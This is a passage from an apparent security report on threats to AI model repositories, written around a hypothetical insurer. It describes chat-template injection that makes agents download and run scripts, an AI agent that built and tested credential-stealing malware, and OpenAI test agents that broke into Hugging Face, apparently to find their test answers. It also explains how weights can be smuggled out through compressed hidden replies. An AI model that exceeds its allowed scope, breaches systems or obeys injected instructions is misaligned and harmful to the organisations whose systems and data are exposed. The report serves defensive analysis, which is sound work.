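Düzgün's scan searched only for programs hidden in GGUF files and for malicious chat templates. A chat template is a small program, stored with a language model, that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the scan examined 572,184 templates. Even if each came from a different repository, more than 80% of the repositories had no template to check. The total of five therefore doesn't rule out malicious pickle files or Python code elsewhere on the hub.

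Two of the five models had a Windows program appended to the file after the weights. Software that loads GGUF files ignores anything there, so the program did nothing by itself. The attacker uploaded the models with clean templates and changed the templates on November 26. The models then began every reply with a command that would unpack and start the hidden program if the user copied it into Windows. Anyone who had reviewed the files two days earlier would have seen a harmless template, which is a good reason to load a fixed revision. The safetensors loader rejects files with extra data at the end, but models in that format can still have malicious chat templates.

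The other three models targeted AI agents. When a user's message contained a common phrase, the template added a false instruction to download and run a script. The attack worked only if the agent had permission to run commands.

The timing of a scan also matters. Protect AI's total had been building up since October 2024, whereas Düzgün's covers what was online on one day. Suppose attackers upload $\lambda$ malicious models a day and each stays online for $T$ days on average. A scan on a typical day will find about

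$$N = \lambda T$$

of them. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a fake model that had been online for three days and had 108 downloads when researchers discovered it in March. Hugging Face removed it within two days of their report, according to *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), which covers four such discoveries. If five days is typical, finding five models on one day would imply about one new model a day, or 365 a year. That is only a rough illustration, since Düzgün's five came from two accounts in the same week, but it shows how a tiny snapshot can be compatible with a steady flow of attacks.

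Suppose the insurer imports 200 models chosen at random from Hugging Face. At Protect AI's rate, it should expect about seven to have a warning. At Zhao and colleagues' rate, it has about a 2.6% chance of importing at least one malicious model, and at Düzgün's rate the chance is 0.03%. Real organisations don't choose at random. The risk is probably lower for one that sticks to well-known publishers, and may be higher for one whose staff search for a famous model and click on the first similar name.

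Download counts don't measure how much harm these models did. Düzgün's five had 2,428 downloads by November 27, and Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports 2,807 at a later check. But one person can download a file several times, and people who downloaded the first two models before November 26 got the hidden program without the template that would start it. Attackers may also inflate the numbers to make a model look popular. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a copy of an OpenAI release that showed more than 200,000 downloads in a day, most of them probably fake.

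None of these scans covers private registries. If an attacker used a stolen account to replace the insurer's claims model, the replacement would not appear on Hugging Face or in any public count. The counts also provide almost no information about backdoors in weights, because the scans mainly check for suspicious code and file structures.

### Malicious models published by an AI agent

Two days before Düzgün's scan, Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories from a single account. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises an investigation by the security company JFrog, which concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the malware. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and JFrog couldn't identify the person directing it.

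The first repository was presented as a version of Meta's Llama but held code that collected passwords, access keys and other settings from the machine that loaded it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine, apparently as a test, and published the agent's API key and database password. Those secrets helped JFrog work out what was behind the account.

Five hours later, the same account published a second model, which had no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face. Its code searched for folders of stored models and for database and messaging system settings, which suggests the attacker was targeting a particular model-serving platform. An attacker could use this information to steal other models on the platform. The code would have run only if the user had allowed the repository's Python files to run.

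The malware sent the data it found to a repository on Hugging Face. A company that blocks connections to unknown servers might still miss this, because its machines contact Hugging Face every day to download models. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes an earlier case in which other criminals used a malicious JavaScript package and kept stolen data in private Hugging Face datasets.

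JFrog found no sign of a real victim. All 13 repositories belonged to one campaign. Nine held malformed files for testing how a loader behaved, two appear from their names to have been for stolen data, and only two held credential-stealing models. A count of repositories could therefore make an agent's trial and error look like many separate attacks, and this may happen more often as agents make it easier to try again under a new name.

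### How flagged models get into other software

In an October 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues looked for uses of the 16,977 models that Protect AI's database listed as unsafe in January 2026. That is far fewer than the 51,700 the company reported in April 2025, perhaps because the earlier count included weaker warnings or some models had since disappeared.

The researchers found the names of 3,757 flagged models, or 22.1%, in public code on GitHub, where they appeared 21,313 times across 5,040 code repositories. Some of that code becomes finished software. Sixty-eight of the models appeared in projects that published software packages, mostly container images, and 657 appeared in applications hosted on Hugging Face.

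Being fine-tuned from a flagged model was a weaker warning sign, since only 43 of the 419 such models were flagged themselves. More may have the same weakness, because Nguyen and colleagues found that the scanner hadn't checked most descendants of one popular sentiment classifier. A fine-tuned model can also lose the weakness if its makers save it in a safer format.

Nguyen and colleagues then examined how programs load these models. They took 1,156 Python files from 817 projects, left out test code, and used software to trace each model's name from where it first appeared to the function that downloaded or loaded the model. An algorithm picked out the most common patterns, none of which included checking the file's digest or verifying who had made the model. Any conditions in the code before loading were practical, such as checking whether a copy was already on the disk.

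This is good evidence that such checks are uncommon, but some teams may still make them. An algorithm that looks for common patterns will tend to miss a check that only a few careful teams use. A company might also verify its models in a separate step before the Python program starts, which this method wouldn't detect.

The study also compared each model's flagged weakness with the way the code loaded the model, and found 553 cases where loading could trigger the weakness. Pickle or similar formats were involved in 533 of them. Of the 533, 272 used a loading function that Nguyen and colleagues classed as having no safeguard, and the other 261 left out or turned off an available safeguard. Separately, 48 calls explicitly allowed the repository's own code to run.

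The 261 probably include some safe cases. Nguyen and colleagues counted a program as unprotected if it used the Transformers library without explicitly requesting safetensors, but the library uses a safetensors file anyway when the repository has one. They also counted calls to PyTorch, a common machine learning library, that didn't specify the setting for loading only weights. PyTorch 2.6 and later turn that setting on by default, as ThreatRoundup notes in its account of the JFrog case, so a call that is dangerous on an older version can be much safer on a newer one.

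Nguyen and colleagues searched code without running it, so they can't say how many of these programs ever loaded a harmful file. They also caution that projects using private registries may behave differently. The insurer could find out how its own projects behave more easily than an outsider, because it can search all its code for loading calls, see which library versions its servers run and check which accounts those programs use.

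## Case reports: breached repositories and stolen models

Penetration testers stop before they do harm, and a scan can find an exposed credential without showing whether anyone used it. Real breaches provide some of the missing evidence. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's production systems. They were apparently looking for the answers to their test, so they had little reason to steal or alter models. The case is useful mainly for showing how much a company can establish afterwards about the models an intruder might have touched.

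### What the intruders reached at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that intruders gained unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials used by the company's services. Hugging Face cut off the intruders on July 13 and disclosed the breach three days later, when it was still assessing whether customers' or partners' data had been affected.

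A longer report, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on July 27. According to its summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the intruders accessed no customer content except five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to the test. The only customer records they read were operational data about dataset searches.

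*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a commentator's analysis from August, lists what the intruders accessed besides those five datasets: an internal database, production clusters, service credentials and a small number of source code repositories. One stored secret contained 136 keys. But Hugging Face's controls refused 84 operations on its stores of credentials and cluster keys, so some internal protections worked.

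A single stolen credential gave the intruders administrator rights over several clusters. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, someone had mistakenly put the account in a highly privileged group when setting it up. The penetration testers kept finding the same weakness, a service identity that could do far more than its job required.

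The intruders also gained write access to source code. noze reports that they opened a pull request (a proposed change for others to review), but also that Hugging Face found no unauthorised commits (saved changes) or branches. These statements are hard to reconcile, because a pull request normally consists of commits on a branch. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives a narrower account, that no unauthorised change shipped in the company's software. This account is safer to rely on, and it is consistent with a pull request that nobody accepted.

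### How Hugging Face looked for changes

Hugging Face's strongest statement was about its own software. The first disclosure describes the company's container images and published packages as "verified clean", and noze adds that they matched their expected digests. Comparing digests is a good test if the intruder couldn't have altered the expected ones. A company can run it on its own packages because it built them and knows what they should contain.

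In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said only that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or hosted applications. Neither that disclosure nor the published summary of the longer report explains how the company checked. Checking models is harder because Hugging Face didn't make most of them. Their owners upload new versions every day, and the company has no separate record of what each owner meant to upload.

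Hugging Face keeps a history of every model in Git, which records each ordinary change and the account that made it. The company could have searched for changes made during the breach by accounts whose tokens the intruders held. That search would miss a file replaced directly in storage, as in Hawkins's attack on SageMaker. To find such a replacement, the company would have to recompute the digests of stored files and compare them with those in the history, which is a lot of work for more than three million repositories.

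The first disclosure, on July 16, also did not mention private models, so the insurer could not have learned from it whether a fraud model kept in a private Hugging Face repository was affected. The July 27 summary mostly resolves this uncertainty, because it reports that the intruders accessed no customer content beyond the five datasets, and customer content includes private models. As a precaution, Hugging Face advised all users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

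OpenAI's August 2026 technical report describes how agents made a trusted image name in an internal repository point to substituted content. The effect resembles that of a moved alias. The company found no evidence that any workload had run the substituted content.

That last finding has little outside confirmation. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed the agents' behaviour without payment from OpenAI, but its review did not cover OpenAI's investigation process or the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure.

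### Attacks on training clusters

Attackers can also start by compromising the machines used to train models. These machines hold the weights of the models in training and, as Hawkins noted, often credentials for other systems.

Two large attack campaigns have targeted Ray, a library that spreads computation over many machines. Its interface for submitting jobs doesn't require a login, so anyone who can reach it over the network can run code on the cluster. Ray's maintainers dispute that this is a flaw, because they intend the software for strictly controlled networks, and they never issued a direct fix. VentureBeat reported that many security scanners ignore flaws marked as disputed, so companies that relied on those scanners had no warning.

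The first campaign, ShadowRay, ran from September 2023 to March 2024, according to the *ShadowRay* entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a general catalogue of cyberattacks. Its victims included organisations in education, cryptocurrency and biopharmaceuticals. R Street Institute's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign* describes it as reportedly the first observed campaign against AI workloads. Oligo Security, which discovered the campaign, found that attackers had controlled some of the machines for at least seven months.

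The attackers stole secrets and data from running AI workloads and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. The secrets included tokens for OpenAI and Hugging Face accounts. Some of these tokens might have let the attackers replace a victim's models, but it isn't clear that anyone did so. Creative Collaboration's *Thousands of servers hacked in ongoing attack targeting Ray AI framework* (2024), a repost of a press story, states that the attacks "led to the tampering of AI models". The ATLAS record reproduced by PromptRiskDB says only that stolen Hugging Face tokens "could" make this possible. Oligo's own later summary of the campaign mentions mining, stolen secrets and stolen data, but no altered model, so the press story may well have reported a possibility as fact.

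A different group of attackers exploited the same weakness in 2025. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports that more than 230,000 Ray servers were by then exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand during the first campaign. Only some of these servers were confirmed as vulnerable or already compromised, and others were decoys that security researchers had set up to attract attackers.

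The second group mainly mined cryptocurrency. It looked for clusters with expensive graphics processors and limited its use of the ordinary processors to about 60% so the owners wouldn't notice. It also searched for cloud credentials, and it used Ray's own scheduling feature to run its code on every machine in a cluster. The attackers had a remote connection to one cluster open for 22 hours. That would be long enough to send out the 140 GB language model seven times over the 100-megabit line in the earlier example.

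Lumelsky and Elbaz don't report that anyone used the access this way. Money is a likely reason. The processors these attackers preferred rent for three to four dollars an hour, so mining cryptocurrency on someone else's makes money immediately, whereas a stolen claims model is valuable only to a buyer who wants to sort claims letters. An attacker with a different motive would have had the same access.

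### Models leaked by people who could already read them

The best-known cases of copied weights didn't require a break-in. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to approved researchers for non-commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta had given the weights to many people, and any of them could pass on a copy.

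Meta sent takedown notices to websites that hosted the files or tools for downloading them, but it couldn't recall the copies people already had. Developers were soon fine-tuning LLaMA. Vicuna, a popular derived model, was at first released only as the differences between its weights and Meta's. This formally respected Meta's licence because users still needed the original weights, but anyone could combine the differences with a leaked copy.

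A model made by Mistral, a French AI company, was leaked in January 2024. An anonymous user uploaded a compressed 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral's commercial model. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. He described it as an older model that Mistral had made by retraining Meta's Llama 2.

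The leaked file was a quantized copy, but users still converted it back to a 16-bit format and merged it with other models. The conversion did not restore the precision lost in quantization. Mistral had put a watermark in the copy, an identifying mark that can help trace a leak to the recipient. A watermark can discourage someone who expects to be identified, but it does not help retrieve leaked files.

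Both leaks were of model weights that the organisation in each case had deliberately given to outsiders. An internal repository has the same problem on a smaller scale, because staff can take copies when they leave.

### Designs stolen without the weights

In the most important criminal case about AI trade secrets, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential documents to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and the spring of 2023 while building ties with technology companies in China. The documents described Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of them work together, and a specialised network card. According to the US Department of Justice, they came to more than 2,000 pages.

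In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of stealing trade secrets. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison and each theft count up to 10. None of the charges involved model weights. A competitor couldn't run Google's models with these documents, but it might learn how to build the machines that train such models, which could be worth more in the long run.

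Google's logs recorded the uploads but did not prevent the theft. Ding pasted text from Google's files into a notes application, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded those, which attracted no attention at the time. Google found the uploads only at the end of December 2023, when it searched the engineer's past network activity after learning about Ding's outside business. By then, the first uploads were more than a year and a half old, but the logs were still good enough to support a prosecution.

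An intrusion at OpenAI also exposed designs, though on a smaller scale. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about its technology from an employee forum. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models.

### What trade secret law requires of the owner

A company whose model has been stolen will probably rely on trade secret law, which protects valuable confidential information without registration. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners sue in federal court. Information qualifies as a trade secret if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. The same definition applies in criminal cases such as Ding's.

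The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, sets three similar conditions. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with it, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Member states have written these conditions into their national laws.

The insurer's fraud model could meet all of them. So could an adapter trained on the insurer's claims letters, because the adapter's weights are not public, even though the downloaded base model is public and therefore not secret.

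Both laws allow a competitor to develop the same thing independently, for example by building its own fraud model from its own data. A competitor may also study a product it obtained lawfully, unless a valid contract forbids this. It may not knowingly use stolen weights. Training a model on the outputs of another company's model is harder to classify, and much may depend on the terms under which the company provided them.

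Trade secret law doesn't require perfect security. In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), a dispute over drawings of printing press parts, a US appeals court judged whether precautions were reasonable by weighing their cost against the protection they gave. Rockwell had given many copies of the drawings to suppliers, who needed them to make the parts. The court decided that this didn't automatically defeat the claim and that a jury should weigh the evidence.

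A company can still lose a case if its controls are weak. In *Yellowfin Yachts v. Barker Boatworks* (2018), a boat builder restricted access to its customer information and protected it with passwords, but also encouraged a salesman to keep it on a personal phone and laptop. The salesman had refused to sign an agreement containing a confidentiality clause, and the company never gave instructions about securing or deleting the data. The appeals court held that no reasonable jury could find these efforts sufficient. In 2020, Germany's Higher Regional Court of Stuttgart likewise took a very critical view of a company that let employees store secret files on private devices without password protection.

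In the Ding trial, the defence reportedly argued that Google's documents couldn't be trade secrets because thousands of employees had access to them. The jury evidently disagreed, but Google could also point to confidentiality agreements, guarded buildings and network monitoring. A thief's lawyer could make a similar argument about a model repository. If the insurer has a strict policy for its fraud model, but every serving program and half the data science team can read its files, the lawyer could question how secret the model really was. A company with such broad access and none of Google's other protections would be in a worse position than Google was.

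Mensch wrote that Mistral had distributed its leaked model "quite openly" to early customers, which could weaken a claim that the model was a trade secret. Confidentiality agreements with those customers could still have protected it, because sharing a secret with people who have promised to keep it doesn't make it public.

Publication is harder to recover from. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court refused to stop a man from publishing software based on a secret method for scrambling films, because the material had already spread so widely online that it was probably no longer secret. The owner of leaked weights may still have a claim against the person who leaked them, but will have much more trouble stopping people who download them after they have spread widely.

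European law may also apply to some derived models. The directive covers "infringing goods", which include products whose design or functioning benefits significantly from a stolen secret. A model fine-tuned from stolen weights seems to fit, but a court would first have to decide whether a file of numbers counts as goods. The owner would also have to prove that the derived model came from its weights, which would require good records of its own model versions.

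### Whether copyright protects weights

Copyright would have a big advantage after a leak because it protects published works as well as secret ones. But no leading court has settled whether a developer owns a copyright in its weights.

The main objection in the United States to copyright in model weights is that copyright requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), an appeals court confirmed this requirement in a case about a picture whose owner had named an AI system as its only author. Engineers choose the training data, architecture and settings, but an algorithm calculates the weights, and nobody chooses their individual values. Copyright also excludes methods and processes, and weights are arguably just part of one.

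Developers can reply that their many choices shape the result and that the law already protects computer programs, defined broadly as instructions that bring about a certain result in a computer. Whether weights are instructions is debatable, because they are numbers that the program loading the model uses in its calculations.

European copyright law requires a work to be its author's own intellectual creation, which raises much the same problem. The EU also has a separate database right that protects substantial investment in collecting, checking or presenting data, but it probably fits weights badly. The EU's Court of Justice has held that investment in creating data, rather than collecting existing data, doesn't count, and training creates the weights. The items in a protected database must also be independent of each other, but a single weight means almost nothing without the rest.

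Even an untested copyright claim has some practical use, because US law provides a quick procedure for asking a website to remove infringing material. Trade secret owners have no equivalent. Meta used the copyright procedure against a LLaMA download tool in 2023. But a takedown notice is only the sender's claim, and a website that complies with it doesn't establish that the copyright exists.

The insurer would be unwise to rely on copyright to protect its fraud model. Access limits and confidentiality agreements offer better legal and technical protection.

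### What "no evidence of tampering" is worth

Companies choose which breaches to disclose and in how much detail. According to the New York Times, OpenAI's executives told staff and the board about the 2023 intrusion but not the public or the FBI, partly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. A theft of designs or weights can easily go undisclosed too, since many disclosure rules concern personal data.

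Disclosure after the 2026 breach was also uneven. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted the victim's 23-page report with a short list from OpenAI, whose models had carried out the attack. OpenAI published its long technical report in August. In September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* described how outside investigators, working from public traces, had still found many kinds of agent behaviour that nobody had reported.

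Hugging Face was unusually open by comparison, and it corrected its account when the evidence changed. But it was investigating its own breach, although with help from outside specialists. Secure Blink notes that the July breach wasn't the platform's first exposure of credentials. In May 2024, the company announced that it suspected unauthorised access to secrets belonging to some of its hosted applications. Here too, the public didn't learn whether anyone had used the secrets.

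The value of a clean result depends on how likely the checks were to find a problem. Let $p$ be the chance, before anyone looks, that an intruder altered a model, and let $d$ be the chance that the checks would find the alteration if it existed. If the checks raise no false alarms and find nothing, the remaining chance of an alteration is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

Suppose the probability $p$ that a model was altered is 10%. If thorough checks with a 95% chance of finding an alteration find nothing, $p$ falls to about 0.6%, whereas after a quick look with a 25% chance of finding one, it falls only to 7.7%. The company can truthfully announce in both cases that it found no evidence of tampering.

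The Hugging Face investigation shows how much $d$ can vary even when the logs are complete. The intruders had encoded their traffic, and according to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. The investigators found the rest after working out the key. If they had stopped at the simple search, some of the secrets they missed might have stayed in use.

Companies often have no logs showing whether a model was copied, because Amazon's and Google's cloud storage services don't record file reads unless the customer turns this on. An insurer that had kept the default settings could truthfully report no evidence that anyone had copied its fraud model, because it would have no record of who had opened the file. Logs can also expire before a company discovers an intrusion. In the first ShadowRay campaign, a company that deleted its logs after 90 days could have lost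 those covering the first four months of a seven-month intrusion.

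## Access controls and the attacks they stop

The insurer can use logs to find out who opened its fraud model, but only after someone has taken a copy. Access controls are meant to prevent the theft or tampering. Each control blocks a particular step of an attack and leaves others open.

### One account for each model

Suppose the claims model's serving program runs under an identity that can open the claims model and nothing else in the repository. Malicious code in that model can still run and read incoming letters, but it can't read the fraud model. In the earlier notation, giving each model its own service identity shrinks $R(s)$.

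A serving program also doesn't need to write to the repository. Removing that permission helps, since every attempt by the read-only account in ModeLeak to change something failed. But read-only access doesn't prevent theft, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. The storage service receives the same request whether it comes from the serving program or from a thief using the program's credentials.

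The stolen accounts in Hawkins's attacks on Amazon's platform had permissions from Amazon's ready-made policies. The storage policies cover every bucket in a customer's account, so separate identities would help the insurer little unless it wrote its own policies, each limited to one model's folder.

Sometimes the platform chooses the identity that a deployed model runs under, as Vertex AI did. The customer can then separate models only by putting them in different projects. Palo Alto Networks recommends keeping test and production environments separate and letting very few people deploy models in a project that holds sensitive ones.

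Short-lived credentials reduce the risk from old tokens left in scripts. A token that expires after an hour has probably stopped working by the time someone finds it, and one that opens only a single repository does less damage if it still works. Expiry protects much less against malicious code already running on the machine, which has time to swap a model file within the hour and can request a new credential whenever the real program can. Unit 42's malicious agent fetched its service account's credentials every time someone called it.

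### What Google changed in 2026

In response to Unit 42's report on Vertex AI agents, Google advised customers to replace the overly broad default account with a restricted one of their own. It also changed the deployment process, so the researchers' published code may no longer work. OECD's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026) dates Unit 42's report to March 31.

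The default account's tokens covered Gmail and Google Drive, and customers couldn't narrow their scope, but one safeguard still worked. An agent also needed a separate permission to open anything there, which Google didn't grant by default.

By August, Google was recommending a newer option, an identity tied to a single agent. According to Google Cloud's *Set up the environment*, this identity starts with permission to write logs, call models and use the agent's own sessions, memories and sandboxes. Google Cloud's *Use agent identity with Vertex AI Agent Engine* describes the identity as more secure than a service account, which several agents may share. But the shared Google-managed account remained the default.

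Following the setup guide exactly can also grant more access than necessary. For customers who supply their own container, the sample command lets the default account read container images throughout the project, and some of those images may contain models. The guide also tells people who stage code in a bucket to request the Storage Admin role on the whole project, although it says they need the role only for that bucket. A careful administrator would grant both roles more narrowly.

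### Writing, approving and overwriting

If the insurer's training job can add version 8 but can't move the "production" alias, an attacker who takes over the job's account can't put a bad version into use directly. Separating write access from approval is the most direct defence against an attacker moving the alias. It failed in Hawkins's SageMaker attack because the attacker could replace the files behind an approved version.

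Storage that blocks overwriting closes that gap. Two settings are easy to confuse, and Google's storage offers both. Object versioning keeps the old file when someone saves a new one under the same name, which helps with recovery, but a program that loads the file by name gets the new one. A retention policy blocks replacement and deletion for a set period.

Neither setting stops someone from moving the "production" label back to version 3 of the fraud model, because doing so doesn't alter any files. To prevent that, the registry also has to withdraw version 3's approval, and the deployment system has to check that a version is still approved before deploying it.

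If an action needs approval from two people, one stolen account isn't enough to carry it out. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends rotating the approvers to make collusion harder and considering what happens when an emergency needs an immediate response. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing the rule cryptographically, for instance by splitting a key so that neither person's part works alone.

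A second approver can notice that nobody planned a change to the fraud model, but they can't see a backdoor among billions of weights. They will probably approve a backdoored version if its tests look normal.

### Loading models in isolation

The safest place to open an unfamiliar model is a temporary machine with no network connection, no stored credentials and no access to the service that issues them. Another program can fetch the file beforehand. Any malicious code in the model will still run, but it will have no credentials to steal and no way to send data out. The organisation can then save the weights in safetensors format and delete the machine.

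Containers often fall short of this, as Wiz found at Hugging Face when code in one could obtain the host machine's credentials.

According to Hugging Face, the July 2026 intrusion began when a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in dataset processing to run code on a worker machine. The intruders then took over the underlying machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Any service that opens strangers' files needs isolation, even if it never loads a model.

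Hugging Face fixed both weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened its admission controls, the rules for what a cluster will run. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Isolation has worked in some tests. Wiz found little to exploit when it ran applications on Hugging Face, and Saraf and Balassiano's code got only limited access on Vertex AI. But isolation doesn't protect against altered weights, which are still altered when they leave the temporary machine.

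### Why traffic limits protect adapters poorly

A limit on outgoing traffic works even if the defender never discovers how the attacker got in. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, nobody can steal more than 10 GB from a data centre that has sent out only 10 GB. The hard part is setting the limit high enough for the models' legitimate responses.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, modelled an attacker who controls a server and hides pieces of the weights in its replies to fake users. Let $M$ be the model's size, $c$ the factor by which the thief compresses it, $E$ the data sent to each user per day, $N$ the number of fake users and $s$ the share of each reply that can carry hidden data. The theft takes

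$$T = \frac{M}{c\,E\,N\,s}$$

days. If the defender has a probability $p$ of noticing on any given day, the thief finishes undetected with probability $(1-p)^T$.

For the 70-billion-parameter model and the adapter from the earlier examples, suppose the thief can copy out 1 GB a day, with a 2% chance of being discovered each day.

| Stolen file | Size | Time | Chance of finishing undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
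| Full model, 16 bits per parameter | 140 GB | 140 days | 6% |
| Full model, 1.15 bits per parameter | 10 GB | 10 days | 82% |
| Adapter | 66 MB | 95 minutes | 99.9% |

The 1.15-bit figure comes from Brown and colleagues' experiment on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A thief can compress a model more severely than a company serving customers would, because they can repair the damage later by fine-tuning. After training on a billion tokens, the repaired model was only 1.6% less accurate than the original on a general knowledge test.

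It's less clear that this works on larger models. A 7-billion-parameter model compressed to about 1.5 bits scored 48.5% on the same multiple-choice test, where guessing gets 25%, although it was repaired with far less data. Brown and colleagues suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold, but they base this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and didn't test a repaired model of that size.

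A limit on outgoing data can protect even an adapter if the legitimate outputs are tiny. To make stealing the adapter take 140 days too, the insurer would have to cut the limit from 1 GB a day to about 470 kilobytes. That is far too little for a chatbot with thousands of customers, but a claims sorter that returns a ten-byte label could still handle about 47,000 letters a day, ignoring network overhead.

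*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends another rule, which lets a server send a message only in reply to a request. This stops malicious code in a model from opening its own connection to an attacker, but the code could still hide data in replies.

### Keys that only verified hardware can obtain

Ordinary storage encryption is little help against a stolen service account, because the storage service decrypts files for any account with permission to read them. In confidential computing, the key goes only to hardware that has proved what software it is running:

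1. The insurer encrypts the model and keeps the key in a separate key service.
2. When a server starts, a protected part of its hardware records digests of the firmware and software it loads.
3. The hardware signs that record with a key built in during manufacturing.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the record with an approved list. If they match, it sends the decryption key in a form that only that hardware can open.
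5. The server decrypts the weights in memory that its operating system and administrators can't read.

If a model file is encrypted, someone who copies it from storage gets only scrambled data. Encryption works for huge models and also for small adapters, which traffic limits protect least. If the encryption also detects changes and the program that loads the model refuses unencrypted files, an attacker without the key can't substitute altered weights.

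Malicious code that runs inside the approved program can still read everything in it. Thiergart and colleagues therefore allow only signed code near the weights and ban interactive programming. They also warn that an attacker might leak data by combining operations that are harmless separately, and that current hardware has no defence against this. Protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on the main processor, and commercial products generally aren't guaranteed to withstand physical attacks. According to SecurityWeek's report on RAND's 2024 study, the necessary measures, including this kind of hardware, could take five years to put in place.

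### How good the evidence is

The columns are the four routes by which harm can spread from a writable repository. "Failure" means an attack worked where the control was missing or inadequate, "test" means someone attacked a system with the control in place, and "judgement" means the only support is expert reasoning. A dash means the control doesn't block the route.

| Control | Code that runs on loading | Altered weights in derived models | Moved alias | Training on a tampered model's outputs |
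|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity for each model | Failure | – | – | – |
| Short-lived credentials for one repository | Failure | Judgement | Judgement | Judgement |
| Separate rights to write and approve | Test: bypassed through storage | Judgement | Judgement | Judgement |
| Approval by two people | Judgement | Judgement | Judgement | Judgement |
| Versions that nobody can overwrite | Failure | Failure, in a mock-up | – | Judgement |
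| Isolated loading | Failure; tests with some success | – | – | – |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | Failure | – | – | – |
| Keys only for verified hardware | Judgement | Judgement | – | Judgement |

A "failure" shows that the attack is real, but not that the control would have stopped it. Comparing the same attack with and without a control would give much better evidence, but none of the penetration tests did this. Almost all the practical evidence concerns malicious code. For the other routes, the main reason to expect these controls to work is that an attacker who can't change a model or its alias can't use those routes.

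### What is compulsory and what is advice

Very little of this is compulsory for the insurer. NIST's general catalogue of controls, *SP 800-53*, is mandatory for US federal agencies but optional for private companies. Even for agencies, its standard baselines leave out approval by two people and the specific control on preventing exfiltration, which are optional additions. NIST's *SP 800-218A* (2024), which covers AI development, recommends protecting weights in proportion to the risk, with measures such as encryption, approval by several people and isolated networks.

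The US National Security Agency and its partners, including agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, give more specific advice, also voluntary, in *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024). They recommend storing weights in a highly restricted zone or dedicated security hardware, and inspecting imported models in a secure area before use.

Britain's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It requires separate environments for developing and tuning models, enforced by technical controls. ETSI, a European standards body, based its own AI security standard on the code. An organisation that claims to follow either document must meet its "shall" items, but adopting either is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose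 models, but it doesn't prescribe this list of controls, and an insurer's claims-sorting model falls well outside that category.

Frontier laboratories have made more detailed promises about their own weights. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its stronger security standard lists limits on outgoing bandwidth, two-person authorisation, formal change management and control over the software on staff computers. The standard is meant to stop non-state attackers. Anthropic itself sets and can revise the underlying policy, which had reached version 3.3 by May 2026.

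A commitment of this kind covers only the attackers it lists. In a dispute on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a critic argued that the policy should cover theft by insiders at the cloud companies that host Anthropic's models. A reply on the company's side said this was out of scope. An insurer that rents its servers faces the same question about insiders at its hosting company.

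The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels based on RAND's scale. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from the same company rather than a commitment, proposes giving applications only a narrow interface to the weights. It warns that repeated queries through this interface can still reveal approximate weights or details of the architecture.

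### What the controls cost

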